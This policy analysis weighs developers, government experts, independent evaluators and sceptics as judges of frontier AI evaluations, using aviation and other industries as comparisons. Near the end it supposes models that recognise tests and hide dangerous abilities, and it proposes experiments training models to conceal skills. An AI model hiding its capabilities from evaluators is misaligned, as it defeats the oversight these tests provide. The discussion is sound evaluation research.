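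IFP wants more money for CAISSI, so it has a reason to emphasise how unprepared the government was. But the executive order that followed is consistent with its account. The order told CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. These instructions would have been less urgent if such arrangements had already worked well in April. This evidence is indirect, since the order doesn't mention Mythos or describe who had access to it.

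The EU mainly lacked authority. Its AI Office had staff working on advanced models but could not demand access to them until August. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. Virkkunen pointed out that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the AI Office's powers took effect. Until then, the EU depended on the developer's goodwill, as the American and British governments still do.

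The White House took until June to issue an order that turned its response into standing arrangements. It had planned to issue the order in May but abandoned the signing, according to binarybreakaway. BGR's comparison suggests that the length of early access was one of the disputed points. If the same model appeared under the new order, the NSA could test it before other trusted partners received it, and CISA would have a formal role. But both agencies would still need the developer's agreement, and the order gives CISA no right to a copy of the model.

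## Where the capacity should sit

When Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic could interpret its own tests, UK AISI could check them, and the Federal Reserve could make banks fix their systems, but no institution could do all three. People who want to change this disagree about which institution to strengthen. Some trust developers to judge what test results mean for risk. Others would build up government expertise, or have independent evaluators make that judgement under public supervision. Sceptics doubt that anyone can interpret current tests well enough to call a powerful model safe.

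### Developers as their own judges

The first argument for placing the capacity with developers is that they have the training records, the failed tests and the people who built the model, and can act on a bad result within hours. Supporters add that developers have good reason to judge honestly because a catastrophe would ruin their reputation and invite lawsuits and strict regulation. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, agree that a company's internal auditors know the product and have immediate access to it, but point out that these auditors also serve private interests.

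Critics can dispute the claim that developers know their models best. Anthropic did not discover that it had given METR an inaccurate answer about its training until METR asked for details. But METR could not have found the evidence without Anthropic's staff. Developers may therefore have the best information and still need someone else to question them about it.

Developers can restrict a model quickly. OpenAI paused some internal work with GPT-6 Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. But a developer can release a model just as quickly, before anyone else has looked at the evidence. One solution would be to let developers restrict a model immediately on their own judgement, but require a second opinion before they release it or lift the restrictions.

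The main objection is that companies have commercial interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which draws on conversations with dozens of specialists, argues that these interests lead companies to prioritise tests of performance and of safety problems that could embarrass them, so problems that matter more to society may get less attention. Defenders can reply that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though both companies could have earned money from the models. These cases show that developers sometimes choose caution, but not how often a risk team has persuaded itself to approve a launch, because companies have no reason to disclose that.

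### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers judge part of their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of Boeing's employees to check designs on its behalf. They checked much of the 737 MAX, including MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019 after MCAS reacted to false readings, and 346 people died.

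The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification work independently. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.

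The FAA had a large staff and the power to refuse certification, but neither helped with a system it didn't know it should worry about. Supporters of delegation can fairly say that the FAA could never check every part of an aircraft itself, and that American airlines had an excellent safety record under delegation. On this view, the FAA's mistake was to delegate MCAS without understanding it well enough to know that it should keep that part. A government that leaves the interpretation of AI tests to developers would likewise need people who can recognise which parts of that work to keep. It would also be in a weaker position than the FAA if, like the American and British governments, it had no power to refuse a release.

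### Experts inside government

Supporters of government expertise argue that some threat models depend on secret intelligence that only governments have, such as whether a foreign state is trying to steal a model. They also argue that only governments can compel a company to act, and that officials deciding whether to do so need advisers who don't work for the company. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) adds that only a government agency has the convening power and authority to get companies and researchers to agree on what to measure.

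The argument is more about what governments could build than what they have, because few have both an intelligence agency and legal powers over developers. The American and British governments have intelligence agencies but lack the European Commission's legal powers over developers, and the Commission has no intelligence agency.

Its supporters also disagree about how much authority it needs. Brookings wants a centre that companies use voluntarily, as they do when they submit facial recognition software to NIST for testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers testing meaningless without the power to block a release, and compares the voluntary system to letting a pharmaceutical company set the standards for its own drugs. It pointed out in May 2024 that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it had requested. Voluntary access has worked better since then,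 but UK AISI still can't require developers to provide access.

Low pay and slow procedures are the most common practical objections, but the British government freed its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute's chair told Transformer that this let it act like "great startups within government". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* instead proposes a federally funded research centre for the United States, a private organisation that works for the government and can compete with industry for staff. Developers could provide the money. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and industries such as pharmaceuticals and finance help pay for theirs through fees.

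Political pressure is harder to deal with. The US centre lost one director within days and reportedly had to stop publishing its results. Brookings recommended in 2025 that Congress establish the centre permanently in law and staff it with nonpartisan experts. That would make it harder to abolish, but a permanent agency can still give in to pressure. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. A legal duty to publish the experts' conclusions, including those managers reject, would address the problem more directly.

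Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticizes the order on classified cyber testing for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving the Government Accountability Office no role. If political appointees changed a finding, Congress might never learn of it.

### What nine other industries do

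Stein and colleagues compared nine existing inspection systems to work out who should evaluate AI models. These systems cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

The researchers rated each industry on seven conditions, such as the severity and uncertainty of its risks, the cost of checking companies' claims, and the sensitivity of the information. They used rough proxies, such as salaries for the rarity of the necessary skills and the number of news search results for public concern. They then compared these ratings with how much of the work public bodies do themselves, from developing tests to collecting and judging the evidence.

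Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, information was sensitive, and a few large companies dominated the market, as in aircraft safety and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors do most of the checks on radio devices and company accounts, where there are far more products or companies to cover and mistakes do less damage.

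From this pattern, the researchers derive a procedure for deciding who should do an AI evaluation. A government first asks whether the evaluation is so critical that it needs an independent evaluator. It then asks who has the necessary skills, staff and access, or could acquire them efficiently, and chooses the type of evaluator that fits both answers. The result is a division of work:

| Type of work | Who should do it |
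|---|---|
| tests for critical risks that require deep access to the model or sensitive information | public bodies and outside experts they appoint |
| standard benchmarks that need only ordinary access | private evaluators under public oversight |
| audits of a company's management and most audits of its security | private auditors under public oversight |

Stein and colleagues accept evaluators chosen by the developer only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. For the most critical tests, they suggest teams of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. This would give the government access to the developer's knowledge without leaving the conclusion to the developer.

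The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether the division prevents accidents, an important limitation that it acknowledges. It assumes that a system works well if it suits the conditions in its industry. Aviation has the high level of public involvement that the study's theory recommends, yet regulators still certified the 737 MAX.

### How many public employees this would take

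The staffing estimates in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* start with the number of US public employees who work on audits in each industry. The researchers then adjusted these numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

| Industry | Current staff | Adjusted to the size of the AI industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
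| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 | 20–40% |
| Accounting | under 30 | under 30 | 70–90% |

They conclude that a jurisdiction like the United States could need hundreds of public employees for AI evaluations. They call this a rough first estimate, and the highest figures deserve little weight. The estimate based on nuclear cybersecurity, 1,250 to 2,000 people, multiplies a real staff of 40 by between 31 and 50 because that industry is so small. The AI industry has also grown far beyond $25 billion since 2024, so the same method would now give several times as many employees, even though a company that doubles its revenue doesn't necessarily release twice as many models.

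A better basis is another of the researchers' assumptions, that a demanding evaluation needs up to a dozen people for each threat. Suppose five developers each have one model under assessment for four threats:

5 models × 4 threats × 12 people = 240 people

This estimate is also in the hundreds, and it doesn't assume that staffing needs rise with revenue. The number would be lower if the releases were spread over the year or if AI tools did much of the reading.

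The think tank Pour Demain considers the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030, Christoph reports. (Transformer's warning that 160 people might be too few referred to the whole office, which has many other duties.) Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people just before the office's new powers took effect. The Commission's figure for its AI safety unit was slightly higher, at over 40 of the more than 140 people in the whole office, according to Agence Europe. The safety and compliance units together had 71 people by August 2026.

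At a dozen people per threat, a unit of 36 could investigate three threats from one model, with nobody left for anything else. If half of Pour Demain's 160 were evaluators, they could investigate six threats at once, but that would cover only one model and half of another in the example above. The AI Office would still depend on outside experts when several developers released models in the same month.

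### How well the comparison holds in 2026

In one respect, the comparison with nuclear power and aviation is more convincing now than in 2024, when Stein and colleagues described the severity of AI risks as uncertain and debated. Since then, OpenAI has concluded that one of its models has Critical cyber capabilities, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems. Under Stein and colleagues' procedure, these events strengthen the case for direct public involvement.

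Practice has partly gone the other way. Anthropic itself chose METR, which has the deepest known access of any outside evaluator there. Stein and colleagues' procedure would reserve that kind of access for public bodies and experts those bodies appoint.

In several of the industries in the study, public bodies first learned about the technology through continued access, then used what they learned to write more standardised guidelines. Private auditors took over more of the work later. In AI, by contrast, private evaluators are gaining experience inside developers before most governments have either access or standards. Stein and colleagues warn that private organisations may have little incentive to share what they learn, and recommend giving public bodies access to evaluators' information as well as developers'.

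The proposed division also relies on a distinction between benchmarks and other evaluations that has become harder to draw. It gives benchmarks to private evaluators because these tests are relatively standardised and rarely involve sensitive information. But METR derived three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of software tasks, and recognising that none was reliable took expertise. An official procedure would have produced a single number without making it reliable. Tests that remain informative for years suit private auditors much better than tests that a new model can make obsolete within months.

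### Independent evaluators under public supervision

Many of the people with the most experience testing AI models work for organisations such as METR and Apollo, and supporters of the third view want to use their expertise there. They argue that evaluators who don't sell AI models have less reason than developers to favour a release, and that a public supervisor can accredit these evaluators, punish poor work and act on their findings.

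Critics point out that evaluators who depend on developers for access or contracts aren't fully independent. A government could remove part of this dependence by choosing and paying the evaluators itself. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this can matter. In a 2013 experiment cited by Stein and colleagues, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

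Rechecking AI evaluations would be harder than rechecking the smoke from a chimney, because nobody can measure a model's danger as directly. But a supervisor could have a second team repeat some tests and reread a sample of transcripts. Finding enough evaluators may be the larger problem. Random assignment requires several qualified teams, and Christoph thinks the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models independently is even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

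Independent evaluators also lack the power to stop a release. A supervisor solves this only if it has that power and uses it. Requiring officials to publish their reasons for rejecting an evaluator's warning would at least make inaction visible.

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a form of supervised evaluation for the US government's classified cyber tests, to address the NSA director's double role in setting and applying the standard. IAPS, a Washington think tank, gives a slightly different account, in which the director must consult White House officials and NIST on the threshold. But consultation is a weak check because the director can disregard the advice, and the director still makes the final decision on each model.

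Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity and AI. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early.

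The assessors would be much more independent of developers than most current evaluators are, and they could catch technical errors, such as too low a token limit. They would be less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department and has worked with some of the same centres. The public still wouldn't see the results. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts. These contracts would avoid a long tender, but the assessors would still have to fit their work into the 30 days the order allows for early access.

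### The sceptical argument

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that the right people could learn enough from current tests to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Sceptics reject this, arguing that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model lacks one. If a mistake could be catastrophic, they argue, a release needs strong evidence of low risk, and adding experts won't help if the tests can't provide that evidence. They conclude that governments should limit AI development without waiting for proof that a particular model is dangerous.

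Barnett and Thiergart make the technical part of this argument most clearly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They accept that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities and help to assess some risks of misuse. But they argue that, with current methods, evaluations can't set an upper bound, reliably predict what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks of autonomous systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked, has since called for international limits on the computing power used to train AI models, which would apply regardless of how a model performs in tests.

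The Ada Lovelace Institute reaches a similar judgement about evaluations for a different reason. It argues that safety depends on the product built on a model and the people who use it, as well as the model itself. Testing one version may also provide little information about the next. But the institute recommends more testing in real settings, combined with the power to block a release, rather than giving up on claims of safety.

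The strength of the sceptical argument depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier example, a developer put the chance that its model was over a threshold at 10%. Two independent negative results were enough to rule this out when releasing a dangerous model without safeguards was 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the probability has to fall below 0.01%, which takes seven independent negative results.

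Seven tests of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that 1 in 100 dangerous models recognises every test and hides its abilities. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and one of those always passes, along with at most 900 harmless models. The probability that a model with perfect results is dangerous is therefore at least 1 in 901, or 0.11%. That is more than ten times the limit, and having more experts read the results would not reduce the probability.

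The best reply is that precautionary limits also require interpretation. Somebody has to decide how much computing power to allow, and a limit that seems safe today may not be once researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less. A limit on training also does nothing about existing models, whose abilities can increase with better tools and larger token budgets, and governments would need evaluators to notice the increase. Anyone who wants to relax a limit will also have to argue that doing so is safe enough.

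Sceptics can accept most of this and still want to change evaluators' job to looking for signs of danger that justify tighter limits. Nobody would then treat a lack of such signs as permission to go ahead. The drawback could be considerable, because a strict limit would also block harmless and useful models. Brookings takes the opposite position on what safety measures have to achieve, arguing that they can't prevent every risk but can reduce substantial risks to manageable levels. That standard is reasonable for many kinds of misuse but much harder to apply to a catastrophe that could happen only once.

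### Questions that evidence could answer

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much benefit to give up for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Others are about facts that researchers could investigate.

It is unclear how often developers and outside evaluators reach different conclusions from the same evidence. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising its reasoning, but one evaluator's reviews of one company are a small sample. To find out, developers could give an outside team the complete records before each release, and the developer and the outside team could each commit to a judgement before seeing the other's. If outsiders rarely found a higher risk, the case for leaving the judgement with developers would be much stronger.

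A government could find out how much secret intelligence changes a risk assessment by asking two groups of equally skilled analysts to assess the same test results, with only one group given access to classified reports. Large differences between their assessments would favour placing experts inside government. If the groups usually agreed, independent evaluators could do more of the work.

**Do evaluators reach different conclusions when developers don't choose them?** A government could repeat the Gujarat experiment by assigning some accredited teams at random and letting developers choose others. Detecting a moderate difference would take many evaluations, and few teams are currently qualified, so this might take years.

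Nobody can directly measure how often tests miss a real dangerous capability. But researchers could train models to hide a harmless skill and see how often evaluators who don't know about it find it. If the best teams regularly failed, this would support the sceptics. If they nearly always succeeded, tests could justify more confidence than sceptics allow. However, a skill that researchers have hidden may be easier to find than one that a model has learned to hide by itself.
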